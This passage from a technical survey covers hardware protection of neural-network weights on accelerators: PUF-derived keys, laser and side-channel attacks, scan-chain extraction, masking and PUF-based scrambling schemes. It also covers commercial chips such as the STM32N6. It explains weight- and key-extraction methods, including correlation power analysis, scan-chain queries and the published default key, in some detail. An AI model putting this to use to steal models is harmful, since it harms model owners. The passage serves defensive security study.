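Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory*, showed that an infrared laser can expose such a key. They scanned the back of a chip with the laser while slightly varying the supply voltage. Transistors that were switched on reflected the light differently from those that were off, so one scan revealed the contents of every register at a chosen moment. Silicon is transparent to this light, and on some devices the attacker doesn't have to damage the chip. But the attacker has to stop the chip's clock at the right moment or find a key that the chip has failed to clear. Parvin, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *True-PolyTronik*,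 note that the same technique has extracted data from blocks of SRAM, and propose a defence that uses a different kind of transistor.

Krachenfels and colleagues attacked a 60-nanometre FPGA. Recent phone chips have much smaller transistors, packed too closely for an infrared laser to separate easily, so the attack may not work as well on them. The attack also requires a specialised microscope, though laboratories that diagnose faulty chips already have one.

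An attacker may be able to target the error-correction step without seeing the key. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* mentions attacks on this step that use side channels or deliberately cause faults. Because the chip corrects the same secret at every start, an attacker can restart it and repeat the measurement as often as necessary. An attacker with access only to the flash memory can also alter the helper data to reveal the PUF response, as described earlier.

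#### After the attacker opens the chip

Helfmeier and colleagues write that designers generally assume tampering will change a PUF but seldom check. They report that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing the response of its SRAM PUF. The transistors that determine the start-up values occupy a very thin layer, and grinding away the silicon behind them leaves them intact.

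Manufacturers also want a PUF to give the same key in heat and cold and after years of use. A circuit that tolerates those changes is likely to tolerate some tampering too. Helfmeier and colleagues therefore see a conflict between making a PUF reliable and making it sensitive to tampering.

SRAM PUFs are not strictly unclonable. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam to alter the transistors of a second chip until it gave the same response as the first. They attacked their own demonstration PUF, not a commercial product. An attacker who only wants the weights doesn't need a clone, because they can calculate the key once they know the response. A clone would help an attacker run a stolen model on hardware that accepts only one device's key.

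### Coatings and enclosures that change when breached

Some PUFs measure a protective layer around the chip instead of the chip's transistors. For a coating PUF, the manufacturer spreads a coating over the chip, and sensors underneath measure the coating's electrical properties to produce a key. Cutting through the coating changes those properties. Helfmeier and colleagues accept that this would rule out the physical readout that works on SRAM PUFs, leaving attackers only less invasive methods.

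The same idea can protect a whole circuit board. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, study a foil that wraps around the board and contains a mesh of electrodes. At startup, a circuit inside derives the key from the capacitance measured where the electrodes cross, which differs slightly from foil to foil. If someone has drilled through the foil, many of the measurements change and the circuit derives the wrong key. While the device is running, a faster circuit watches for new damage. Older enclosures needed a battery to keep their sensors working for the product's whole life, but this one can safely lose power.

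The foil is also useful for neural networks because it encloses the DRAM and the bus as well as the accelerator. It also keeps probes away from the chip's own power supply. Maringer and Hiller assume, without testing it, that power analysis is infeasible because an attacker could measure only the current of the whole board.

The difficulty is that the foil needs error correction too, because its capacitances change with temperature, humidity and age. A code that corrects too many errors would also repair the damage from a thin needle and give the attacker the key. Maringer and Hiller calculate how much secrecy remains:

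secret bits per cell = *I*(enrolment; device) − *I*(enrolment; attacker)

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one measurement reveals about another. Suppose the undamaged device recovers 2.5 bits of the original measurement from each cell, and an attacker who has drilled a hole recovers 2 on average. The difference is half a bit per cell, so a 128-bit key needs at least 256 cells.

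In one practical scenario, they find that a foil needs at least 459 cells, each measured to 3 bits, for 128-bit security. In another calculation, 1,400 cells are enough if the breach destroys 18% of the values, or 36% if the attacker has analogue rather than digital measurements. A needle that destroys fewer cells than the designer planned for could still succeed. They also prove that the helper-data schemes in earlier designs can't reach the required security without leaking part of the secret. They calculate what is possible but don't construct a practical code.

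The foil is meant for high-security equipment. A phone maker would have to wrap and enrol every board, and repairs would become much harder.

### The multipliers need usable weights

Even a perfect PUF protects only the key. Helfmeier and colleagues point out that attackers have long been able to read data from a chip's internal wires after the chip has decrypted it. They conclude that against a fully invasive attacker, a PUF "adds only a layer of obfuscation".

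In an accelerator, the weights are exposed in the on-chip buffers and on the wires that lead to the multipliers. Reading them there takes more work than reading a key. For the example model, the attacker would have to read the full contents of an 8 MB buffer more than 400 times and piece the readings together. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and with it the attacker can decrypt an ordinary copy of the DRAM. Krachenfels and colleagues give pay-television cards as an example of products that all contain the same key. One successful attack is enough for such products, as it is when devices share a model key.

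Some designs never restore the original weights. The in-memory chip from Rajendran and colleagues, for example, flips its inputs to match the flipped weights. But the chip holds both the scrambled weights and the correction settings, which together give an attacker a working model.

In-memory computing makes invasive attacks easier in other ways. If the cells keep their contents without power, the attacker can switch the device off, open the package and probe the stored weights. Lee and colleagues add that the cells' regular layout makes electromagnetic leaks easier to measure. In some types of memory, reading a 0 draws a clearly different current from reading a 1.

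### Weights from power and radiation

A circuit draws current when its bits switch between 0 and 1, so its power use depends partly on the data. The changing current also produces electromagnetic radiation, which an attacker can measure with a small coil near the chip. A recording of the power use or radiation during one run is called a trace.

The overall shape of a trace shows when each layer starts and ends. To find a weight, the attacker usually needs many traces and correlation power analysis. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. The attacker multiplies each value by a series of known inputs and predicts the power from the number of 1 bits in each product. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably correct.

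Microcontrollers are the easiest targets because they do one operation at a time. *AI Attacks AI*, by Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, describes work by Batina and colleagues that recovered the structure and weights of networks on two microcontrollers. An accelerator runs many multiplications at once, so each measured trace mixes their signals. Potluri and Koushanfar surveyed model theft through hardware and found that nearly two-thirds of the published attacks and defences concern serial processors, although most commercial neural-network hardware is parallel.

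The number of traces needed to attack parallel hardware varies widely. Dubey and colleagues built an accelerator for a binary network. With its protection off, a first-order attack, which examines each moment of the trace separately, needed only about 200 traces. Yoshida and colleagues needed 100,000 traces to recover nine weights from a systolic array, a grid of connected multiply-and-add units like those in many commercial accelerators. Gupta and colleagues note that this attack targeted only the array, not a complete accelerator.

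A larger model doesn't necessarily need proportionally more traces, because each trace covers every weight the chip used during that run. An accelerator producing 10 tokens per second would generate 100,000 traces, one per token, in under three hours. Separating one multiplication from the others is harder, particularly when the attacker doesn't know the order in which the chip does them.

Attacks on commercial designs have usually recovered less. Won and colleagues found some correlation between radiation from an Intel Neural Compute Stick and the weights of a binary network, but couldn't recover the whole network. Gupta and colleagues tested NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator, on an FPGA with Linux running in the background. Using power and timing measurements, they identified the number and types of layers, the filter sizes and other features of a small network with over 95% accuracy,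 but didn't recover the weights.

Later attacks have gone further. In 2025, Horvath and colleagues used electromagnetic measurements to recover weights from convolutional networks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which contain commercial graphics processors. That year, Kurian and colleagues recovered the architecture, but not the weights, of networks on Google's Edge TPU. Copying a complete network is still difficult, as Qaiss and colleagues found in the simulation described earlier.

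The decryption circuit may be an easier target than the multipliers. Lee and colleagues observe that a cipher has a public design and a short key, so an attacker has far fewer secrets to recover than with a network of unknown design. The attacker can also often see or guess the addresses and counters that AES encrypts. The example accelerator performs about 219 million of these encryptions per token, all with the same key. Protecting only the multipliers therefore leaves the attacker another way to get the whole model.

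### Theft through the test port

To check that each chip works, manufacturers connect many of its internal registers into a chain, called a scan chain. In test mode, an engineer can stop the chip and read the registers out one bit at a time. If this access still works after the chip leaves the factory, an attacker can use it to read a network's internal values. Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent this, because the registers contain decrypted data.

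Potluri and Aysu, in *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, tested this on a simulated accelerator similar to Eyeriss, an MIT research chip. They assumed that the attacker works for an outside testing company, knows the network's architecture, and can read only the results of the activation function. As long as a neuron's output is above zero, a small change *δ* in one input reveals the weight *w* for that input:

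*w* = (new output − old output) / *δ*

In one example, raising the input by 0.1 would increase the output by 0.00385, so the weight is 0.0385. For deeper layers, the attacker searches for inputs that activate only one neuron in the previous layer, so that the effects of different weights don't mix.

The attack recovered all 25,120 parameters of a small digit classifier almost exactly with about 15,000 queries. The best earlier method, which used only the network's final outputs, needed about 600,000 and was less precise. Potluri and Aysu used 64-bit weights and left compressed networks for future work. A 4-bit weight has fewer possible values, but a chip that rounds its results could hide the small changes the attack depends on.

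The simplest defence is to disable test access permanently before selling the chip, though the manufacturer then can't use it to diagnose faulty products. Potluri and Aysu suggest that existing protections for cipher chips, such as resetting the registers when the chip enters test mode, could also work.

### Splitting values into random shares

Masking protects a running chip by never handling a secret value as a whole. The chip splits each value *x* into random shares, for example:

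*x* = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ ⊕ *x*₃

Suppose the weight is 6, or 0110 in binary. The chip picks two random shares, 1011 and 0101, and calculates the third, 1000, so that XORing all three gives 0110. An attacker who sees 1011 and 0101 learns nothing about the weight, because each of the 16 possible values of the third share would give a different weight. The chip picks new random shares each time, so the power used for any single share has no fixed relationship to the weight.

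The accelerator can keep the weights split into shares from the moment they arrive. If its cipher is also masked, the cipher produces the keystream as three shares, and the chip XORs the ciphertext with one of them. This gives three shares of the weight, which go to the multipliers without being combined.

XOR is cheap to mask because the chip can process each share separately. AND is much more expensive because every share of one input has to meet every share of the other. A common method, called threshold implementation, calculates *a* AND *b* as three output shares:

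*y*₁ = *a*₂*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₃ ⊕ *a*₃*b*₂

*y*₂ = *a*₃*b*₃ ⊕ *a*₃*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₃

*y*₃ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁

Each line leaves out one share of each input, so no part of the circuit handles enough information to reveal *a* or *b*. But each of the many AND gates in a multiplier becomes nine AND gates and six XOR gates, and the chip needs extra random bits to keep the output shares independent.

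Lee and colleagues report that masking the multiply-and-add circuits this way raised one accelerator's energy use to 37.9 times the unprotected level. Restricting the weights to powers of two reduced this to 5.5 times, because multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits, which the chip can do separately for each share. The final design needed 64% more area. The restriction hardly affected accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but those networks are far smaller than a language model.

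Arithmetic masking uses ordinary addition instead of XOR. The chip splits an input into two numbers, called shares, runs the network's sums on each, and adds the results. This suits multiplication and addition, but ReLU depends on whether a result is negative, which neither share reveals. Dubey and colleagues therefore switched between the two kinds of masking, and each conversion took extra work. Their first design also leaked the sign of some results, so they added a circuit whose power use didn't depend on the sign.

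Even at 5.5 times the energy, masking adds far more than memory encryption, which added 16.5% per multiply-and-add in Lee's edge accelerator. A designer could mask only the cipher, which would protect the key with less overhead but leave the multipliers exposed. Shuffling the order of the multiplications would also help by making traces harder to line up, but Lee and colleagues put the overhead of many such defences at around twice the area and power or more.

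Lee and colleagues describe a design that divides the shares between two chips. An in-memory accelerator stores one share of the weights, a secure host processor uses the other, and the host adds their results. An attacker who opens the accelerator finds only random numbers. But the design doubles the total arithmetic and leaves half of it to the host, which defeats the purpose of an accelerator for a large model.

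#### What the security proof assumes

Cryptographers evaluate masking under the probing model, which assumes an attacker can place up to *t* probes on a circuit's wires during each period, such as one clock cycle, and read the exact values on those wires. A correctly masked circuit with at least *t* + 1 shares provably reveals nothing about the secret to this attacker. With three shares, for example, the circuit is secure against any two probes.

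The model also covers power measurements to some extent. A power trace includes all the shares at once, so an attacker can combine several points statistically, but noise in each share makes this harder. Krachenfels and colleagues cite a result showing that the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. The proof depends on enough noise, and on shares that are truly random and don't influence each other in the physical circuit.

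The laser method reads every register in one scan, which breaks the assumption that an attacker has a limited number of probes. That limit seems reasonable for needles, since the most advanced commercial probing station in 2020 had eight. Krachenfels and colleagues used the laser method to extract complete keys from masked AES circuits. When they knew where the key registers were, the work grew only in proportion to the number of shares. Otherwise, they took several scans and used a logic-solving program to find the key. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover an attacker with this equipment.

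### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip. It lets a processor add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and the result is also encrypted. An attacker who opens the processor, measures its power use or copies its memory can recover only ciphertext.

According to a 2024 review by Lee and colleagues, CKKS is the most popular scheme for neural networks. Each operation adds a little noise to the ciphertext, and too much noise makes the answer wrong. The processor must therefore stop regularly to remove the accumulated noise, a step called bootstrapping. In the review, bootstrapping took several seconds to several minutes, depending on the settings, and could account for 95% of the running time. By comparison, the example accelerator produces a token in a tenth of a second.

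Special hardware makes this faster. One FPGA design ran 9.5 to 456 times faster than earlier processors and graphics chips, and simulated custom chips were faster still. However, the custom designs need large on-chip memories and expensive manufacturing processes. A phone accelerator has too little on-chip memory to hold even the unencrypted weights.

Who holds the decryption key also matters. Usually, a customer sends encrypted data to a cloud computer and uses their own key to decrypt the answer. To protect weights on a customer's device, the model's owner would have to keep the key, and the device would have to send each encrypted answer to the owner for decryption. The device could not work offline, and the owner would see the answers. Storing the key in the device would avoid this, but anyone who extracted it could decrypt the weights.

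## What have PUF-protected accelerators achieved, and at what cost?

The best-tested accelerator with a PUF is an in-memory computing chip that researchers from MIT and IBM presented in 2024. It takes a key from its own memory cells, decrypts its weights with a standard lightweight cipher, and masks its arithmetic. More than a million power measurements revealed none of its data, but each operation took up to 16 times as much energy as on an unprotected version. Reported overheads for other designs are much smaller, but several of these designs exist only in simulation or software, and many use the PUF to control a simple change to the weights that may not keep them secret.

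### The MIT and IBM chip

Ashok, Maji and colleagues (2024) present the chip in *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute (IMC) Macro* as the first in-memory computing design protected against both power measurements and bus probing. Its arithmetic circuits sit among ordinary SRAM cells. The array is too small to hold a whole model, so the chip loads one piece at a time from external memory and reuses each piece as much as possible before loading the next. The weights therefore still cross a bus that an attacker can probe.

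#### A key from the memory cells

An ordinary SRAM PUF gives its response only when the power comes on. This chip can measure its cells without a restart. Ashok, in *Secure Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications*, describes three steps:

1. The chip writes a fixed value to the cells, so that their earlier contents can't affect the result.
2. It uses a transistor to break the feedback loop in each cell, then reconnects it. The cell settles at 0 or 1, depending on which side is stronger.
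3. It reads the cells in the usual way. After several rounds, it takes each cell's more common value.

The PUF adds little hardware because it reuses memory the chip already needs. Different memory addresses give different keys. The manufacturer reads the key once, in a secure environment, to encrypt the model for that chip.

The prototype has no on-chip error correction, which a product would need. About 14% of the cells on the Arduino boards described earlier changed value at least once in 1,000 readings, so a 128-bit key from similar cells would include about 18 unstable bits. Majority voting wouldn't fix all of them, and the measured overhead doesn't include a decoder to correct the rest.

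The PUF only supplies the key. The chip uses the Ascon cipher to decrypt each piece of the model's weights only when needed. Ashok and colleagues also masked the Ascon circuit to protect its key from power measurements. Ascon suits masking because AND is the only operation in its rounds that adds much overhead when masked.

#### Masking without a stream of random bits

Masked circuits usually need fresh random bits in every clock cycle. An in-memory accelerator does so many operations at once that generating those bits would take a lot of energy. Ashok and colleagues redesigned the arithmetic so that the chip needs random bits only once, to split the data into shares.

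The chip multiplies with XNOR gates, which output 1 when two bits match, instead of AND gates. If 1 stands for +1 and 0 stands for −1, XNOR multiplies the two numbers, because equal signs give +1 and opposite signs give −1. Like XOR, it works on each share separately, so a masked multiplication takes the equivalent of 6 simple logic gates, compared with 48 for the usual masked AND. The chip has to convert numbers to this format as they enter the array, but Ashok reports a negligible effect on the network's accuracy.

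The team also removed the half adders, which add two bits. With random inputs, a half adder's carry is 1 only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a full adder, which adds three bits. Lee and colleagues explain that full adders therefore keep the shares more evenly distributed, which reduces the need for fresh randomness.

The shares are still only approximately uniform, but the standard security proof for this kind of masking requires exact uniformity. The evidence for the chip's security therefore comes more from measurements than from proof.

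#### A million measurements

Ashok and colleagues attacked the chip with correlation power analysis. They also ran a leakage test, which compares power traces for a fixed input with traces for random inputs. A clear difference would mean that power use depends on the data, even if nobody knew how to exploit it. With more than a million traces, the attack failed and the test found no clear difference. According to MIT News' *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing*, about 5,000 samples were enough to steal information from an unprotected chip. The protection therefore raised the number of samples needed at least 200-fold.

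The researchers kept electrical noise very low, which made the attack easier, so an attacker in the field would need more traces. But at one trace per token, as in the earlier example, the device's owner could collect a million traces in about 28 hours.

For comparison, Ashok and colleagues list a conventional accelerator from 2023 that withstood more than 200 million traces of correlation power analysis. It shuffles its operations and adds circuits to even out its power use. These protections reduced its energy efficiency by a factor of only 1.76. This suggests that a designer who can do without in-memory computing may get similar protection for much less energy. It doesn't show that the 2023 chip is safer, because the two chips have different architectures and the teams tested them under different conditions.

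The MIT and IBM tests of the chip covered power measurements and bus probing, but not the laser scans described earlier, which can read every share at once.

#### Sixteen times the energy

The team measured the chip at 0.55 volts and 80 MHz. Ashok reports that, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the numbers passed from one layer to the next), protection cut the chip's efficiency from 14.4 to 0.89 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Each operation therefore took about 16 times as much energy. Performance per unit of chip area fell from 0.67 to 0.061 TOPS/mm², a factor of 11.

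Ashok and colleagues give smaller factors in their summary, 13.0 for energy and 6.2 for area, because they use the results for 1-bit activations. In that mode the protected version completes twice as many operations per second as the unprotected one, so the area factor understates the increase in size. Dividing throughput by area efficiency gives an area of about 0.014 mm² for the unprotected circuit and 0.167 mm² for the protected one in both modes, which makes the protected circuit about 12 times as large.

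According to MIT News, the chip makes a device slightly more expensive and less energy-efficient. That may be true of a whole phone, where the accelerator is one of many parts, but it understates the effect on the accelerator itself.

These factors measure the overhead of the whole protected design, not just the PUF or the cipher. The masked arithmetic probably accounts for most of the increase, because it affects every operation. The chip needs the PUF only to produce a key, and it decrypts each weight once per load, no matter how many times it then uses that weight. Lee's edge accelerator, which has encryption and tags but no masking, had a far smaller overhead.

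A 16-fold increase in power can also be acceptable when the unprotected circuit uses very little. The example language model needs about 14 billion operations per token, or 140 billion per second at 10 tokens per second. At the measured efficiencies, that would take about 0.01 W without protection and 0.16 W with it. This estimate excludes the power for fetching the weights from DRAM, and probably also for writing them into the array. The model would need about 14 of these circuits, plus masked Ascon circuits that could decrypt 35 GB per second. Providing that much masked decryption might be harder than handling the overhead of the masked arithmetic.

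Ashok told MIT News that future work could explore a slightly less secure version that is cheaper and easier to build.

### A ferroelectric array with two modes

Shao, Fu and colleagues proposed an array that works as a PUF in one mode and computes with encrypted weights in the other (*IMCE*, DATE conference, 2024). They evaluated it only in simulation. Its cells are ferroelectric transistors, which contain a layer that can be polarised in either of two directions and keeps its polarisation without power. The direction changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on, so each transistor can store a bit.

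Unlike an SRAM PUF, the PUF mode keeps its secret in the chip when the power is off. At enrolment, the array generates random bits from the transistors' unpredictable switching, or takes them from a separate random number generator, and stores them. The owner can replace them when the device changes hands. But anyone who can read the cells can calculate every response, even if they read them while the power is off, so the design gives up the main security advantage of a PUF over fuses.

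#### Why the machine-learning test is misleading

Each challenge contains a string of bits and selects two columns of the array. The circuit counts how many stored bits in each column differ from the challenge, and the response shows which column has more differences. Shao and colleagues attacked a 32 × 32 array with eight standard machine-learning methods and one that models the circuit. With up to 500,000 challenge-response pairs, the predictions were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The method that models the circuit predicted over 85% of responses when used on an XOR arbiter PUF.

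Shao and colleagues attribute this resistance to the XOR in each cell. But one input to that XOR is a stored bit that never changes, which makes the response much easier to model. Write every bit as +1 or −1, and let *c* be the challenge bits, *a* the bits in the first column and *b* the bits in the second. The first column has more differences when:

*c*₁(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + *c*₂(*b*₂ − *a*₂) + … + *c*₃₂(*b*₃₂ − *a*₃₂) > 0

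Each bracket is a constant, so this has the same form as the formula for an arbiter PUF, which logistic regression can learn easily. The 32 columns form 496 pairs, so 500,000 examples provide about 1,000 per pair, which should be plenty to estimate 32 constants with three possible values each. The tested methods may have failed because they had to learn all the column pairs together.

#### One key bit for a whole row

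The PUF's responses also serve as the keys for the weights. A server sends challenges over an open channel, and the chip turns them into key bits. Someone who can predict the responses can therefore work out the keys.

Even with an unpredictable PUF, the encryption would be weak. The array decrypts while it multiplies, by combining each key bit with an input. All the weight bits in a row share that input and therefore the key bit, so encryption either inverts the whole row or leaves it unchanged. A 32 × 32 array has only 32 key bits for 1,024 stored bits. XORing two stored bits from the same row cancels the key, as it does when a keystream repeats.

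To test the protection, Shao and colleagues encrypted single layers of MobileNet V3, a small image classifier. Its accuracy fell from over 90% to below 10%. When they decrypted the weights with a key that had more than 5% of its bits wrong, accuracy stayed below 30%. As with the schemes described earlier, low accuracy without the right key doesn't show that the weights are secret.

### Hiding the order of the bits

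Parrini and colleagues also use a ferroelectric PUF, but their 2025 design changes the significance of the bits within each weight. For example, swapping the first two bits of 0110 (6) gives 1010, which someone who reads the array without knowing the order would take to be 10.

An in-memory accelerator can process each bit position separately, then shift and add the results. In Parrini and colleagues' design, the PUF controls how far the shift registers move each result, so the chip computes the right answer without first restoring the weights. They report less than 3% extra area and provide a method for choosing between a smaller circuit and stronger protection.

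The bits of a 4-bit weight have only 24 possible orders, and those of an 8-bit weight have 40,320. The total number of keys can still be very large if different parts of the network use different orders. But the stored bits may contain clues to the order, because in the usual signed notation the first few bits of a small number are the same, as in 0010 for 2 and 1110 for −2. If many weights share one order, an attacker could identify the leading bits by finding the positions that agree most often, and a better PUF wouldn't prevent this.

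In *Cross-Layer Security Through Multi-Level Cell Memories* (2026), Tobar, Nassar and Henkel propose a different encoding for weights in external memory. It disguises the weights using the levels of multi-level cells, which each store several bits by using more than two levels. They mention PUFs as an earlier security use for such cells, but tie their own encoding to reconstruction circuits in the accelerator, so the scheme is not clearly PUF-based. If every chip has the same reconstruction circuit, someone who reverse-engineers one chip can decode the weights from all of them. Tobar and colleagues report negligible overhead during inference.

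### A standard cipher in resistive memory

*A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array* (2025) describes a chip that combines a PUF, a random number generator, the PRESENT cipher and neural-network multiplication. All four share an array of resistive memory, which stores bits as high or low electrical resistance. PUF responses differ between chips by 49.87%, close to the ideal of 50%. Combining the functions reduced the area by 69.1%, and running PRESENT inside the array reduced the cipher's latency by 25.9% and its energy by 92.0%.

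This approach uses PRESENT, a published cipher that other researchers can study separately from the chip, so it doesn't rely on a new scrambling method being secure. The memory array only reduces the overhead of running the cipher.

The chip can also encrypt data in the style of a one-time pad. Its random number generator produces 357 million bits per second, so generating a pad for the example model's 28 billion bits would take about 78 seconds. But the chip would need somewhere safe to keep the pad.

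### Using PUF responses on the weights directly

*P3M*, the 2019 scheme mentioned earlier, combines PUFs in on-chip memory with processing in memory. It reports negligible performance overhead and is meant to work even with unstable PUFs. In *ChaoPIM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues object that unstable responses need error correction, which uses extra power, and that the earlier work doesn't detail the PUF's delay and power use. They also point out that P3M leaves all the weights readable during inference, when an attacker could try to recover them through side channels.

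An earlier FPGA scheme by Guo and colleagues uses PUF responses to change the signs of weights. According to *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, the scheme sometimes has to adjust the weights to get stable responses, which affects the network's accuracy.

#### Copy protection for industrial machines

*A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property* (Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to stop competitors from cloning a machine and copying its neural network onto the clone. The program chooses some of the weights at random and gives each one its own PUF challenge. It XORs each weight with the PUF's response and stores the challenge in a helper file, so the correct machine can regenerate the response and restore the weight.

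The team tested this in software with a simulated XOR arbiter PUF and four small networks. Encrypting 5% of the weights in one layer lowered the accuracy significantly, and about 20% was enough for the protection they wanted. They let the copied network run badly instead of making it fail completely, so that the thief is less likely to notice the protection.

Dorfmeister and colleagues assume an attacker who has a copy of the model file but can't query the PUF or watch the program run. The program decrypts the weights when it loads the model and leaves them in main memory, so someone who probes the board or freezes the DRAM could read them without attacking the PUF. The researchers leave attacks on a running program to future work, and they didn't measure speed.

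The helper file is also a problem for larger models, because it needs 12 bytes to record the position and challenge of each encrypted weight. Encrypting 20% of the example model would produce 16.8 GB of helper data to protect 3.5 GB of weights. A cipher with a single PUF-derived key would avoid this, because it can generate the keystream from each weight's address.

### A long key with very few settings

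The permute-and-diffuse scheme in *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection* (2022) takes its key from an Anderson PUF, a circuit for FPGAs that measures small differences in delay. The paper reports tests of the scheme in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, but no hardware measurements.

To scramble the weights, the scheme generates a sequence of numbers with the logistic map, a simple formula with chaotic behaviour:

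next *s* = *λs*(1 − *s*)

Sorting the sequence gives a new order for the weights. A second formula produces numbers to add to or subtract from the weights. The PUF key sets two starting values for the first formula and three for the second.

The paper calculates each starting value by XORing a group of key bits and dividing the result by the number of bits in the group. XORing any number of bits gives a single bit, so each value has only two possible settings, and the five values together have 32 combinations, however long the PUF key is. The printed formulas may contain a mistake. If the designers meant to add the bits, a 256-bit key would give about 336 million combinations, which a computer could still search quickly.

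The paper's own attack test is hard to interpret because it lacks a comparison with a network that started from random weights. An attacker with 10% of the training images (6,000) retrained a fully encrypted digit classifier to 96.02% accuracy, compared with 99.32% for the original. On pictures of clothing, the same type of network reached 80.06%, compared with 91.57%. These results don't necessarily mean the encryption failed, since 6,000 images may be enough to train such a classifier from scratch. With 1% of the data, an encrypted VGG-16 retrained on a harder set of images reached only 14.71%.

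### The designs compared

The table includes Rajendran and colleagues' sign-flipping scheme, which earlier sections describe. The overheads aren't directly comparable, because the designs protect against different attacks and the researchers used different baselines.

| Design | What the PUF does | What changes the weights | Type of evidence | Tests reported | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
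| Ashok and colleagues, 2024 | Supplies a key | Ascon, with masked arithmetic | 14-nanometre chip | Bus probing and over 1 million power traces | 16 times the energy per operation and 12 times the area |
| Shao and colleagues, 2024 | Supplies key bits | XOR with one key bit per row | Circuit simulation | Machine learning against the PUF | Lower energy than SRAM designs |
| Parrini and colleagues, 2025 | Controls shift registers | Reordered bits | Circuit design study | Several attacks, none successful | Under 3% extra area |
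| *A Monolithic Reconfigurable RRAM CIM Array*, 2025 | Provides a security function beside the cipher | PRESENT or a one-time-pad method | Resistive-memory chip | PUF quality | 69.1% less area from combining functions |
| Rajendran and colleagues, 2025 | Selects swaps and sign flips | Reordered and inverted weights | Network tests and circuit estimates | Accuracy without the key | Under 1% extra power |
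| *P3M*, 2019 | Supplies secret bits | XOR | Performance experiments | — | Negligible slowdown |
| *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, 2022 | Supplies a key | Permutation and diffusion | Software | Retraining | — |
| Dorfmeister and colleagues, 2026 | Supplies secret bits for each weight | XOR on some weights | Software with a simulated PUF | Running the model on a cloned machine | 12 bytes per encrypted weight |
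| Tobar and colleagues, 2026 | No clear role | Multi-level encoding | Design proposal | — | Negligible inference overhead |

### How much do the attack tests prove?

Parrini and colleagues report that their design is "robust against all the tested attack strategies". This result rules out only those attacks, at the strength tested. How much confidence it deserves depends on whether the attacks exploit the scheme's structure. Shao and colleagues ran nine machine-learning attacks, apparently without separating the column pairs in a way that would have made the problem easy. The search that broke PUF-keyed column swapping succeeded because it did exploit the scheme's structure.

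The security of the MIT and IBM chip was easier to test because cryptographers outside the team had already spent years looking for weaknesses in Ascon. Ashok and colleagues mainly had to check whether their circuit leaked information. The designers of a new scrambling method also have to show that the method itself is secure, and a few attacks by their own team can't replace years of outside study.

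### No comparison on equal terms

None of these evaluations compares PUF-controlled scrambling with a modern lightweight cipher under the same conditions. Shao and colleagues compare their cells with other PUFs and with other memory that uses XOR. Lin and colleagues reject AES partly because one AES module uses 29.8 milliwatts, then compare their scrambling circuit with general-purpose processors running the same scrambling method. The circuit used about 45 times less energy than a Cortex-A53, a small phone processor, but a dedicated cipher circuit would also use much less energy than a processor running the cipher in software.

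Ashok and colleagues use a modern cipher, but compare their whole chip with other protected chips that have different architectures and manufacturing processes. The resistive-memory chip shows that PRESENT can run more efficiently inside an array, but not whether scrambling would use fewer resources than PRESENT.

A fair test would build a scrambling circuit and a cipher circuit in the same manufacturing process, give both a key from the same PUF, and require them to restore weights at the same speed. Both results would have to include error correction and any protection against tampering. For weights in external memory, the difference would probably be small. By the earlier estimate, replacing Kreyvium with a scrambling circuit that used no power would save only about 1% of a 5 W accelerator's power.

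## Which products on sale protect weights in external memory?

Some microcontrollers on sale can decrypt a network's weights as they arrive from external memory. The chips described here all use a cipher for this, and they come from STMicroelectronics and NXP, only two of many manufacturers. In the family whose documentation explains the role of the physical unclonable function (PUF) most fully, the PUF only supplies the cipher's key. Authentication tags are less common than encryption.

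### Decryption inside the accelerator

The STM32N6 is a microcontroller with a neural accelerator. According to *Neural-ART accelerator™ (NPU)*, a chapter of STMicroelectronics' reference manual for the chip, the accelerator fetches weights directly from external memory, and its bus interface contains a decryption unit. The weights therefore stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. *ST Neural-ART NPU*, a guide from the company for developers, gives the added delay as three or four clock cycles.

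The unit's cipher is based on Keccak-p[200] rather than AES. Keccak-p[200] is a smaller version of the function in the SHA-3 hash standard, and it scrambles 200 bits by repeating a simple round. STMicroelectronics' *How to start with Weights encryption using ST Neural-ART NPU* describes the chip's 12 rounds as a compromise between security and latency. The full 200-bit function has 18 rounds. A cipher with fewer rounds isn't necessarily weak, but outsiders would struggle to judge this one's safety margin because these documents don't explain how the unit combines the function with the key.

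Encrypting data twice with the same settings is documented to return the original, which suggests that the unit XORs the data with a keystream. If so, the keystream depends on the key, the memory address and a number called the encryption ID. Because the supplied software always sets this ID to 0, the owner would then need a new key for each version of the model to avoid reusing the keystream.

#### Keys and gaps

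Trusted software on the chip loads a 128-bit key into the accelerator before the accelerator runs the network. According to STMicroelectronics' *System security*, the operating system can change keys when it switches between models, so several companies' models can share one chip. But because the key passes through software, its secrecy depends on the chip running only trusted code at startup.

The STM32N6 keeps its permanent device key in antifuses rather than a PUF. An AES engine with side-channel protection uses that key and can wrap other keys for storage in external flash. The developer guide leaves managing the weight key to the product's designer. Its sample project uses a default key published in the documentation, AABBCCDD repeated four times. If a developer forgot to replace it, anyone could decrypt the product's weights.

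The hardware can also encrypt intermediate results, but STMicroelectronics' software supports encrypting only weights and other parameters. A large model's intermediate results could therefore cross the bus unencrypted.

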